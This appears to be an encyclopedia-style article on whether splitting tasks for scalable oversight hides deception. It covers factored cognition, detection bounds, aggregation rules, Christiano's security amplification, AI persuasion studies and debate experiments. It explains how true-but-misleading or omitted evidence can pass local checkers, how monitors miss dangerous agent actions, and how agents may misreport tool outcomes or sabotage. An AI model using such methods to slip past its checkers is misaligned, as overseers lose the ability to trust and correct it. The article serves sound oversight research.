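# Does splitting a task hide deception from those who check it?

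## What it means to split a task, and what context is lost

Decomposition, or splitting, means dividing a task, a text or an argument into parts that people or machines then handle separately. AI safety researchers study it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer reliably check, a problem they call scalable oversight. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most existing methods of scalable oversight break a hard-to-judge task into subtasks. Splitting a task removes context, because whoever judges one part does not see the rest, which sometimes contains the sign that something is wrong.

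### Why overseers split work

The overseer is the person or system that decides whether work is acceptable. Often the work is too long to check directly. To check a summary of a novel, for example, an overseer would have to read the novel. The textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* describes a way round this, in which a model summarises short passages, then summarises the summaries, and repeats this until it has covered the book. A person can check each summary against a small amount of text. Ideally, according to the chapter, the parts are independent, so that someone can summarise a paragraph without understanding the book. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, notes that this independence may cause the method to miss the high-level plot.

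Other work is too plentiful for people to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers how anyone would notice if an AI mediator, writing one group statement from 1,000 people's opinions, had invented some of them. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, can also act faster than a person can review. And some work is too difficult for any single expert to judge. For such tasks, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines many weak verdicts, such as an expert's judgement that one particular answer is wrong.

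Subtasks can still require judgement after a task is split. Someone assessing whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers might hand out the subtask of deciding how relevant one experiment is, which is still a matter of opinion. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, each subtask only has to be easier for people to judge correctly than the main task for splitting to help.

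Much of this thinking goes back to Ought, a non-profit that was working on what it called factored cognition in 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether hard problems can be solved through "mostly context-free contributions from individual agents who don't know the big picture". In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 equally able assistants whose answers arrive instantly. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants too. In the design that Ought presented in talks that spring, each participant worked on a single question in an isolated workspace, and could answer it, take notes or send sub-questions to other participants. The isolation was deliberate, because if people exchange only recorded messages, others can inspect the reasoning and machines can learn to imitate it. Ought saw some advantage in keeping those messages short, partly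 for security. It also acknowledged that some problems looked especially hard to split, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader can solve only by drawing on everything the earlier chapters taught. By 2019 Ought was also experimenting with factored evaluation, in which judges each see only part of a piece of work and their verdicts are combined to judge the whole.

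### Three settings and three roles

Splitting occurs in three main settings. In fact-checking, a program cuts a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. In the evaluation of arguments and answers, the pieces are reasoning steps or the criteria of a rubric, a weighted list whose results add up to a score. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that step-by-step evaluation works best in mathematics, where a step often has an answer that a judge can verify immediately, and that open-ended work often has no such answers. In the third setting, a job is divided among several AI agents. This splits the work as well as the checking, since one agent may write code that another runs, and a monitor may watch only one of them.

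All three settings involve the same roles. A decomposer chooses how to split the task. A judge evaluates either one part (a local view) or all the parts together (a whole view). An aggregator, which can be a person, a model or a rule, combines the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that gives each role little context. The decomposer receives one sentence of an answer, the question it answers, and the two sentences before it and the two after it. It rewrites the sentence to keep its meaning when read alone (decontextualisation), then extracts the claims. The judge receives one claim and some evidence from a search. For single sentences, the aggregator is a logical AND, so a sentence counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported.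 If an answer is longer than five sentences, no component receives the whole answer at once.

Other designs divide the context differently. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the decomposer sees the complete answer but none of the source documents, so that the documents cannot influence how it words the claims. The judge then checks each claim against all the documents. The decomposer in *TRUST Agents* (2026) passes on a logical formula along with the claims. If a text states that a policy cut unemployment and raised wages, the formula records that both claims must be true. The formula preserves "and", "or" and "if", but not an impression that a reader gets from the order of the sentences.

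The aggregator's rule also matters. A text with one false claim out of five fails under a logical AND but scores 80% under a plain average.

Sometimes verdicts on the parts do add up to a sound verdict on the whole. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports replaying all 175,187 files through Lean's checker, which accepted every one. Nobody had to hold the whole proof in mind, because each piece refers to the exact statements it relies on and logic fixes how the pieces join. Whether the final theorem really was the Riemann hypothesis needed a separate check. The Lean and Mathlib communities'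 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to compare it with the standard statement, which experts had already vetted. Ordinary prose has no exact rule for joining its sentences, which leaves room for deception.

### Deception, lying and error

Deception here means causing or trying to cause a false belief, even if no single statement is false. The definition includes failed attempts so that it covers those a checker catches, which matter for studying oversight. Philosophers often use "deceive" more narrowly, only for cases where someone comes to believe the falsehood. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition that covers an attempt "whether successful or not".

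Lying is narrower than deception. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call such a reply a palter. A judge who had only Mary's sentence and Valentino's medical records would mark it correct, and would need John's question even to notice that she had not answered it.

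Deception also differs from error. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, imagines an estate agent who tells a customer that a flat has recently been renovated and wrongly believes it himself. The customer ends up with a false belief, but the agent has only made a mistake. With AI systems the line is harder to draw, since nobody can simply ask what the system believed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a behavioural definition instead, under which a system deceives when it gets someone to accept a falsehood that the system does not itself act on as true. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, also require an actual or potential benefit to the system, and they exclude hallucinations, the plausible inventions that language models produce by mistake.

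*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting hallucination as a low-grade form of deception because it too leaves people with false beliefs. The difference hardly matters to a checker looking at one false sentence, which fails under either definition. It matters much more when every sentence is true, because the case for deception then rests on what the author chose to include and how they arranged it. Leaving something out is not enough by itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tells its graders not to count a shortened answer, an omitted irrelevant detail or an open refusal to disclose as deception.

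### Four places where the evidence can lie

Suppose a company tests a warehouse robot and sends its overseer this report:

> We tested the robot's emergency stop in March. In 200 trials, a dummy moved into the robot's path, and the robot stopped in time in every trial. In April we put the robot to work in the warehouse, where it runs on the software we tested.

The evidence of deception may all be in one part. Suppose the test log records only 188 stops, and the company knows it. The third sentence is then false, and a judge needs only that sentence and the log to see this. Splitting does no harm in this case, and may even help by making someone look closely at the number.

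Or the evidence may lie in the relation between parts. Suppose the log does show 200 stops out of 200, and the report reads:

> We tested the robot's emergency stop in March. In 200 trials, a dummy moved into the robot's path. The robot stopped in time in all 200. On 2 April we installed new software for the emergency stop. On 10 April we put the robot to work in the warehouse.

All five sentences are true, but a hurried reader would believe that the robot in the warehouse has passed its test, when nobody has tested the software it now runs. Five judges who each saw only one sentence would approve all five. A judge with the whole report might also miss the problem, but could find it from the dates, without any other document.

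In a third version, the report uses the first wording and everything in it is again true. But the company also ran 50 trials on a wet floor, in which the robot failed to stop 12 times, and the report leaves them out. Reading the whole report will not reveal the omission. A judge needs the log, or enough experience of warehouses to ask about wet floors.

In a final case, the first wording is kept, the log is complete and there were no other trials, but the company has programmed the robot to recognise the reflective markers on the dummy and brake early for them. The evidence is then outside the work altogether, in the robot's code or in near misses with real people. Researchers look for AI misbehaviour in similar places. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes finding it from how users respond to a model. Shi and colleagues list further methods,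 including changing a model's incentives to deceive and examining its internal workings.

This last report also leaves something out, in a loose sense, but the versions are sorted by where a checker would have to look, not by what the author did. Three of the four versions use the same words, so even a judge with the whole report could not tell them apart from the text alone. Splitting does the most direct damage in the version with the dates, because the evidence is visible in the whole report but not in any single part. The damage is less direct in the wet floor version, where a judge who sees only one sentence is probably less likely to wonder what is missing.

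Existing tests focus on fabrication, or false content, the kind of deception where splitting a task does the least harm. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and sorted them by the kind of deception they test. All 50 test fabrication, but only nine test omission, and only three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis.

### Measuring a checker

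Suppose a checker reads 10 deceptive reports and 90 honest ones, and flags 8 of the deceptive ones and 9 of the honest ones. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of deceptive reports it flags, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of honest reports it flags, which is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 8 out of 17, or 47%.

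Precision depends heavily on how common deception is. If the same checker reads 1,000 reports, 10 of them deceptive, it will flag about 8 deceptive reports and 99 honest ones. Its precision drops to about 7%, although the checker is no worse. Fact-checking studies often combine these numbers into one score. In the first example, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of report, is 85%, and F1, which combines precision and recall, is 59%.

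Many detectors give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. AUROC measures such a detector without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose two deceptive reports score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive report scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

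Small error rates on the parts of a text can add up to a large error rate on the whole. Suppose each judge wrongly flags an honest part 5% of the time, the judges' mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to reject the text. The chance of rejecting an honest text split into n parts is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five parts, 34% for eight and 69% for 23. These counts are realistic. The decomposer that Magomere and colleagues trained produced about 8 claims on average, and an older method they compared it with produced about 23.

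It is optimistic to assume that the judges are independent, though. Judges that run on the same model or consult the same source tend to make the same mistakes, so five approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly warns that when a safety assessment rests on several pieces of research, an aggregator that treats related results as independent will be overconfident.

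## The view that splitting hides deception

People who distrust splitting can put their case as a short argument:

1. Some deception shows only in the relation between parts.
2. A judge with a local view cannot use that relation.
3. An aggregator that receives only the judges' verdicts cannot recover it.
4. So deception of this kind passes.

Some deception shows only in the relation between parts. In the robot report with the two April dates, every sentence was true, and only the order of the dates revealed the deception. Some definitions of deception also refer to two parts. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests whether an agent accurately reports what happened while it worked. A failed tool call does not count as deception, but a report that the call succeeded would. A judge who saw only the log or only the report would have no reason to object, because the log would show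 an ordinary failure and the report would describe an ordinary success.

Harm can also be visible only across many requests. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic monitors people who use its Claude models to operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Similarly, several AI agents can each do a harmless-looking part of a harmful job.

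### The limit on a local view

How well a judge can detect deception from a local view depends on how much honest and deceptive work differ in that view. Suppose an overseer receives many reports on robot tests and shows a judge only the sentence about the number of trials from each. Of the honest reports, 80% give an exact number, 15% a round number and 5% no number. Of the deceptive reports, 60% give an exact number, 25% a round number and 15% no number. Of all the features the judge could look for, alone or in combination, the lack of an exact number differs most between the two groups. It occurs in 40% of deceptive reports and 20% of honest ones, a gap of 20 percentage points.

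That largest gap is the total variation distance between honest and deceptive reports, as this judge sees them. It is 0 when the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 when they never look alike. If P(A) is the share of deceptive reports with feature A, and Q(A) is the share of honest reports with it, the distance is the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over every possible A.

A limit on the judge follows almost at once. Whatever method the judge uses, its flags pick out some set of views, and "belongs to that set" is itself a feature. The share of deceptive work with this feature is the judge's true positive rate, and the share of honest work with it is the false positive rate. The difference between them is therefore one of the gaps already considered, and cannot exceed the largest:

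true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A judge who decides some cases by tossing a coin only averages several gaps, and cannot beat the largest that way either.

This is a standard result. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to attackers, and Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software for detecting AI-written essays. In one of Garland's examples, the student whose writing is most like the AI's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, and the university wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation. The software can then catch at most 6% of AI-written essays, however well it is designed. The distance also determines the best possible success rate, which is half of (1 + distance) when half the cases are deceptive (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation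 Distance between Product Distributions*). For the sentence about robot trials, this rate is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Showing a judge more of the work can never reduce the distance, because any feature of a part is also a feature of the whole. The best judge who sees the whole is therefore at least as good as the best judge who sees only a part. Real judges may still do worse with more to read. *Classifier context rot* tested three AI models, Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, as monitors of coding agents. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity came first.

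### Three judges and three bits

In the extreme case, a judge who sees only part of a file learns nothing about whether it is deceptive, while a judge who sees the whole file can tell for certain. Suppose each file consists of three bits, and three judges see one bit each. Honest files contain an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 or 110), and deceptive files contain an odd number (001, 010, 100 or 111). Within each kind, all four files are equally likely.

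Each of the three bits is a one in two of the four honest files and two of the four deceptive files. The distance in each judge's view is therefore 0, and a judge who flags 30% of deceptive files will also flag 30% of honest ones. If two judges share their bits, they see 00, 01, 10 or 11, but each of these pairs comes from exactly one honest file and one deceptive file, so the distance is still 0. Someone who sees all three bits can classify every file correctly by counting the ones, so the distance is 1.

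The same construction works for files of any length n. Williamson (2026) points out in *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* that any n − 1 bits reveal nothing and all n reveal everything. So giving a judge more context may not help at all unless the judge sees the whole file. Williamson also proves that, for long files in which the order of the bits doesn't matter, if honest and deceptive files look identical to anyone who holds a third of the bits, they look almost identical to anyone who holds two thirds. When order matters, as it does in prose, one extra piece can be enough to reveal the deception. Bogdanov, Mande and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena*, describe files in which no k bits reveal anything but some group of k + 1 bits reveals everything.

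Cryptographers build such files on purpose. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can reconstruct it, but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. For k = 2, a dealer writes the secret as a number and draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each person receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. One point reveals nothing, because each possible secret has a line that crosses the axis there and passes through that point. Shamir uses remainders after division by a prime number, which makes all these lines equally likely. For a larger k, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine. The three-bit file also splits a secret, with n = k = 3, and the secret is whether the file is deceptive.

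Secret sharing proves that pieces of information can each reveal nothing even when together they reveal everything. It doesn't show that deceptive reports have this property. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer decides how to divide the secret and can fill the pieces with random numbers. A deceiver has to write parts that make sense, look ordinary when checked separately, and together create a particular false belief. The overseer may also be the one who chose how to split the report.

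### What an aggregator can recover

If all three judges in the example report that they see nothing suspicious, their reports give the aggregator no information. Weighting the verdicts by each judge's reliability doesn't help. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to combine reports from many sensors, including the standard Chair–Varshney rule, which weights each alarm by the logarithm of the sensor's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Each judge's two rates are equal here, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. The rule is optimal only if the verdicts are independent within each kind of file. The three bits don't meet that condition, because in an honest file the first two determine the third.

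If each judge instead reports the bit it sees, the aggregator can count the ones and classify every file correctly. These reports are no longer than verdicts, so the information was lost because the overseer asked for opinions about guilt. Even a crude rule that flags any file containing a one catches every deceptive file, though it also flags three quarters of the honest files. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a majority vote over all n bits can distinguish some files that look identical to any group holding up to a fixed fraction of the bits.

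So an aggregator can recover the relation from some messages but not from others. In real text, the useful message is hard to choose because a sentence contains many details, and a judge who sees only that sentence doesn't know which of them matter. The judge of the sentence about the robot's trials, for example, would have to guess that the month was worth passing on.

Sumers and colleagues avoid this problem by passing on more information about each interaction. They argue that click farms are hard to find when classifiers reduce each interaction to a number. In their system, a model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, and a model then summarises up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. Human raters found 96% of the first summaries accurate enough for judging harm, and 98% complete enough. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025)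 found that models monitoring computer-using agents were 77% accurate on average. Summarising in stages improved performance by up to 13%, but monitoring remained unreliable.

### Weak evidence in every part

Most evidence is informative but not conclusive. Suppose a file has 25 parts, and a different judge gives each part a suspicion score. In honest files, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In deceptive files, the mean is 0.3. The scores are independent, and the overseer accepts false alarms on about 5% of honest files.

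| Rule | Raises an alarm when | Honest files flagged | Deceptive files caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | its score is above 1.645 | 5% | 9% |
| Any judge objects | at least one score is above 2.87 | 5% | 12% |
| Count of mild suspicions | at least 17 scores are above 0 | 5.4% | 34% |
| Pooled scores | the 25 scores add up to more than 8.22 | 5% | 44% |

A single judge does little better than chance. An honest score exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases and a deceptive score in 9%, because the deceptive score's random part only has to exceed 1.345.

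Raising an alarm whenever any judge objects barely improves on this, because 25 judges have 25 chances to give a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each judge may flag only 0.205% of honest parts, since 1 − (1 − 0.00205)²⁵ = 0.05. This moves the cut-off up to 2.87. A deceptive part exceeds that only 0.51% of the time, so the chance that at least one judge objects is 1 − (1 − 0.0051)²⁵, or 12%.

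Pooling works much better because the small shifts add up faster than the noise. Over 25 parts, the shifts total 25 × 0.3 = 7.5, while the standard deviation of the total is only √25 = 5, so deception raises the total by 1.5 standard deviations. The cut-off is again 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.22. A deceptive file exceeds it when noise adds more than 0.145 standard deviations, which happens 44% of the time.

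The total variation distance is 0.12 for one part and 0.55 for the whole file. Avital and colleagues prove that when the parts are independent, the distance for the whole lies, up to constant factors, between the square root of the sum of the squared part distances and the sum of the part distances. Ignoring the constant factor, the lower bound here is about 0.6, close to the true value. If the parts are independent and every part distance is 0, the upper bound is also 0, so the whole reveals nothing. Evidence can therefore appear in the whole but in none of the parts only when the parts depend on each other, as the three bits do.

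Much of the loss comes from the aggregator. The "any judge objects" rule catches 12% and the pooled rule catches 44%, though both use the same local views. Abdelkader and colleagues make the same point about sensors. Reducing an observation to a yes or no loses information, so rules that receive scores generally detect more but need longer messages. Yes-or-no verdicts can still be useful if each judge reports even mild suspicion and the aggregator counts the reports. In this example, doing so recovers most of the difference.

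Pooling can do worse when only one part of a file is strange. Suppose a deceptive file has 24 ordinary parts and one part with a score shifted by 3 standard deviations. The "any judge objects" rule now catches 57% of deceptive files and the pooled rule 15%, because including the ordinary parts dilutes the strange one's score. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies this trade-off for large numbers of parts. When only one part in p carries a signal, a test that adds up the squared scores needs a shift of around p^(1/4) standard deviations, while a test that looks at the most extreme score needs around √(2 log p). For 10,000 parts, that is roughly 10 against 4.3. When at least about √p parts carry a signal, adding up the squares is close to the best possible method. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect can run both tests.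 *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) found in simulations that a combination worked well in both situations.

*DECOR* (2026), a method for detecting deceptive answers, splits the background facts into short units and scores how far the answer misleads about each. Averaging these scores can hide a single high one. In one case, a user wanted to invent an academic award, and a model told them to pick something obscure but plausible. One unit received a high score for this, but low scores on the others kept the overall score low. *DECOR* lists the case among its successes, but the same averaging would also dilute a sign of real deception.

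Pooling has helped to expose unreliable research. Papers on randomised medical trials usually include a table comparing the groups before treatment on characteristics such as age and weight. According to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, some researchers who fabricated trials tried to pass peer review by making the groups look very similar, but were caught because the tables were unrealistic. In 2012 the anaesthetist John Carlisle reported that the figures in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. The investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers (Klang and Olsson, 2026, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*).

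Klang and Olsson used a version of Carlisle's method on 568 trials. The method works out how surprising each row is, converts the results to normal scores, then adds the scores and divides by the square root of how many there are, as the pooled rule does in the 25-part example. They got extreme results for 26.2% of trials, compared with the 10% expected by chance. These results don't show that so many trials were fraudulent. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can separate fraud from honest error.

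The rows may also be correlated. For example, heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the rows in a trial, the share of extreme results fell to 9.2%. In the 25-part example, a much weaker correlation of 0.2 between the scores would raise the pooled rule's false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%. If the aggregator raised its cut-off to bring that rate back to 5%, it would catch only 15% of deceptive files.

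### When a part gives the deception away

The main objection is that the limit is severe only when the parts look ordinary, and much real deception leaves a trace in some part, such as an invented number that contradicts a log. Long work also gives a deceiver more chances to make a mistake. If each of 25 parts has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake that its judge would recognise, about 72% of deceptive files would contain at least one.

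Sabotage by AI agents can leave such traces too. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detect sabotage and catch deception that the model never puts into words. It also uses a model to label whether each of an agent's steps carries out a side task. The labeller is given the text of the step but not the results of tool calls, so it can often recognise an attempt but must always mark its effect as unknown.

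The objection narrows the argument's conclusion without refuting it. The premises show that some deception can pass, but not how much. Existing benchmarks do little to measure the amount, since they concentrate on fabrication. Known cases are also a biased sample, because people mostly learn of a deception when it leaves a trace that someone can find. The 172 retracted papers had passed their journals' checks, and came under investigation only after Carlisle looked at the figures from many trials together.

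## The view that splitting protects the overseer

The case that splitting a task protects the overseer starts from a weakness in real judges. A threat, flattery or a clever bad argument can leave them worse at deciding than if they had never seen the text, though reading more would never hurt an ideal judge. The case comes mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who began publishing it in 2016.

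### How an input can corrupt a judge

Christiano distinguishes two ways a well-meaning judge can fail. A judge might fail by chance, say on one day in a million. Extra judges help with this, because several will rarely fail at once. But a judge might also fail every time it meets a particular input, which Christiano calls an attack. If an argument can convince a judge to sabotage the work, it will also convince ten copies of that judge.

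The corruption can also spread, because judges who share a task send each other messages, and a judge who has accepted a bad argument can pass it on. Adding judges also makes a first failure more likely. If each of 100 judges has an independent 1% chance of meeting an attack, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Suppose the robot company attaches to its report a 20-page essay arguing that emergency-stop tests are unscientific and that overseers who insist on them cause deaths. Reading the essay might make a judge less inclined to ask about the tests. A judge who is shown only the log and the sentence about the 200 trials would never read it.

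### Evidence that readers can be swayed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

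The AI models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached for another eight hours. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied.

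Reading less therefore offered only a little protection. The limited AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about 70% as much as the unlimited AI. Judges who checked the claims one by one would probably have caught many of the falsehoods that participants missed, but accurate claims were about as persuasive as false ones.

These results transfer only partly to trained overseers. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, discussing political questions on which informed people disagree. Nobody asked them to look for deception or gave them a log to check. Knowing about the issue helped a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but an overseer could approve a report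 the day they read it, before the effect had faded. Few people have measured how persuasion affects overseers checking an AI's work, and the eight experts surveyed for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) disagreed about which attempts to sway AI companies' staff would be most dangerous.

### Security amplification

Christiano measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the judge behave badly. Security amplification means using judges to build a system much harder to attack than any single judge.

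Christiano's main proposal for doing this is meta-execution, in which no judge ever sees the whole input. For example, a judge might fail on reading the words "not playing solitaire". When a sentence containing them arrives, the judge in charge receives only a pointer to it, labelled "a sentence". Other judges each see one word and answer questions about it. From their answers, further judges build a description such as "someone is not doing activity X", where X is another pointer. The group can work out what the sentence means without any judge reading the three words together.

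The general argument assigns every question a level of complexity. It works only if the simplest question that can corrupt a judge is more complex than the smallest questions the group divides its work into. Each judge then sees only safe questions, and an attacker can corrupt the group only with an input that still does damage after the judges have split it up. The overseer can then treat the whole group as a single, more secure judge, build a new group out of such judges, and repeat.

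Christiano defines a question's complexity as −log₂ of the probability that a person would produce it when asked for a random question. He assumes that half the time, people produce a question by thinking of a bigger one and picking one of its N subquestions. The same subquestion, such as "When did this event happen?", could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. A subquestion's probability is therefore at least the combined probability of all the bigger questions that lead to it, divided by 2N. It is simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability. With 16 subquestions, the threshold is 1/32, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its source to meet it.

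On this view, splitting a task protects the judge by removing context. If the judge could easily guess the whole task from one piece, the argument would no longer show that the piece was any safer than the task.

Christiano acknowledges that a group of safe judges isn't necessarily safe. One judge might answer "What does the user want?" and another "What action is best according to those values?" Both questions are harmless, but together they can produce a system that single-mindedly pursues a slightly wrong guess about what the user wants. Hackers can similarly take over a computer by combining harmless fragments of its existing programs. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't provide security amplification by itself, but he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

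### How small a view would be safe

Christiano estimated the safe size from how many questions people could test. Someone who wrote a test question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. If they looked for questions likely to cause trouble, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as fast as by random sampling. They could then feasibly find out whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contained an attack. Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain none and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but didn't know where between those sizes attacks would begin. Nobody had run the test, so these numbers are guesses.

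In 2018 William Saunders pointed out that readers of Christiano's work were mixing up two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and passes everything else on without looking at it. Saunders converted Christiano's two numbers into amounts of material:

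| What the overseer sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

With 10,000 choices for each word, two arbitrary words allow 10⁸ combinations. The last row uses only about six choices per word because typical English is predictable, but an attacker doesn't have to write typical English. Even on this more generous estimate, the 19-word sentence about the robot's 200 trials is well past the size that Christiano felt safe with, so a fact-checker who reads whole sentences is not a low-bandwidth overseer.

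If the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in advance and replace the overseer with a lookup table. At 30 seconds per entry, 400 people could fill a table with 10⁸ entries in a year. A table with 10³⁰ entries would be impossible to build. People could inspect the smaller table for bad responses. But low-bandwidth overseers couldn't do any task that a large collection of lookup tables couldn't do, so nearly all the intelligence has to come from how they split the work and combine the answers.

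*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents with a similar design, built to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to an AI agent inside a document or web page. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. The model that does take actions receives only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The shopping agent, for example, reduces each customer review to two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Across three case studies, the attacks' success rate fell to zero. These limits stop a text from giving the agent orders, but a fake review can still deceive the agent by getting a high score. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they try to prevent.

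### Whether small views are enough

An overseer has to be able to do its job as well as be safe. As evidence that it could do so while seeing very little, Christiano described a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. Two debaters look at a picture and argue about what it shows, in front of a judge who hasn't seen it. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first supports this with a simpler claim, such as that the edges of the left ear meet at a 60-degree angle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After playing three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily.

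OpenAI tried a basic version with handwritten digits, in which the debaters revealed six pixels to a judge, a small classifier. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* improves on that experiment by dividing each picture into 36 cells and showing the judge four. With four random cells, the judge recognised 61% of digits. When a helpful selector chose the four cells that best supported the answer of a classifier that had seen the whole picture, the judge recognised 99%, the same as that classifier. On a harder set of pictures, the judge's accuracy rose from 39% to 70%, compared with 71% for the classifier.

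So four cells can be enough if they are chosen to help the judge get the right answer. The same experiments also tested a selector that chose an answer and four cells only to maximise the judge's score. Against a judge trained only on random cells, the selector's answers became less accurate as it searched harder, by between 3.1% and 22.8% depending on the pictures. A judge trained on cells that such a selector had chosen did much better, recognising 96% of digits. In these experiments, four cells out of 36 still left room for manipulation, though a small view leaves less room than a large one.

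The researcher Wei Dai objected that cats are a favourable example, because people can say what makes a cat look like a cat. Most people can tell apart two acquaintances with similar faces but couldn't explain how, because their knowledge is implicit and works only when they see the whole face. A translator who sees a full sentence likewise uses a great deal of knowledge that they couldn't write down as rules. If several people see only a few words each, none of them can use that knowledge. Christiano accepts this loss, and expects that a system which splits its work finely enough may end up without any knowledge of French, looking words up in a dictionary.

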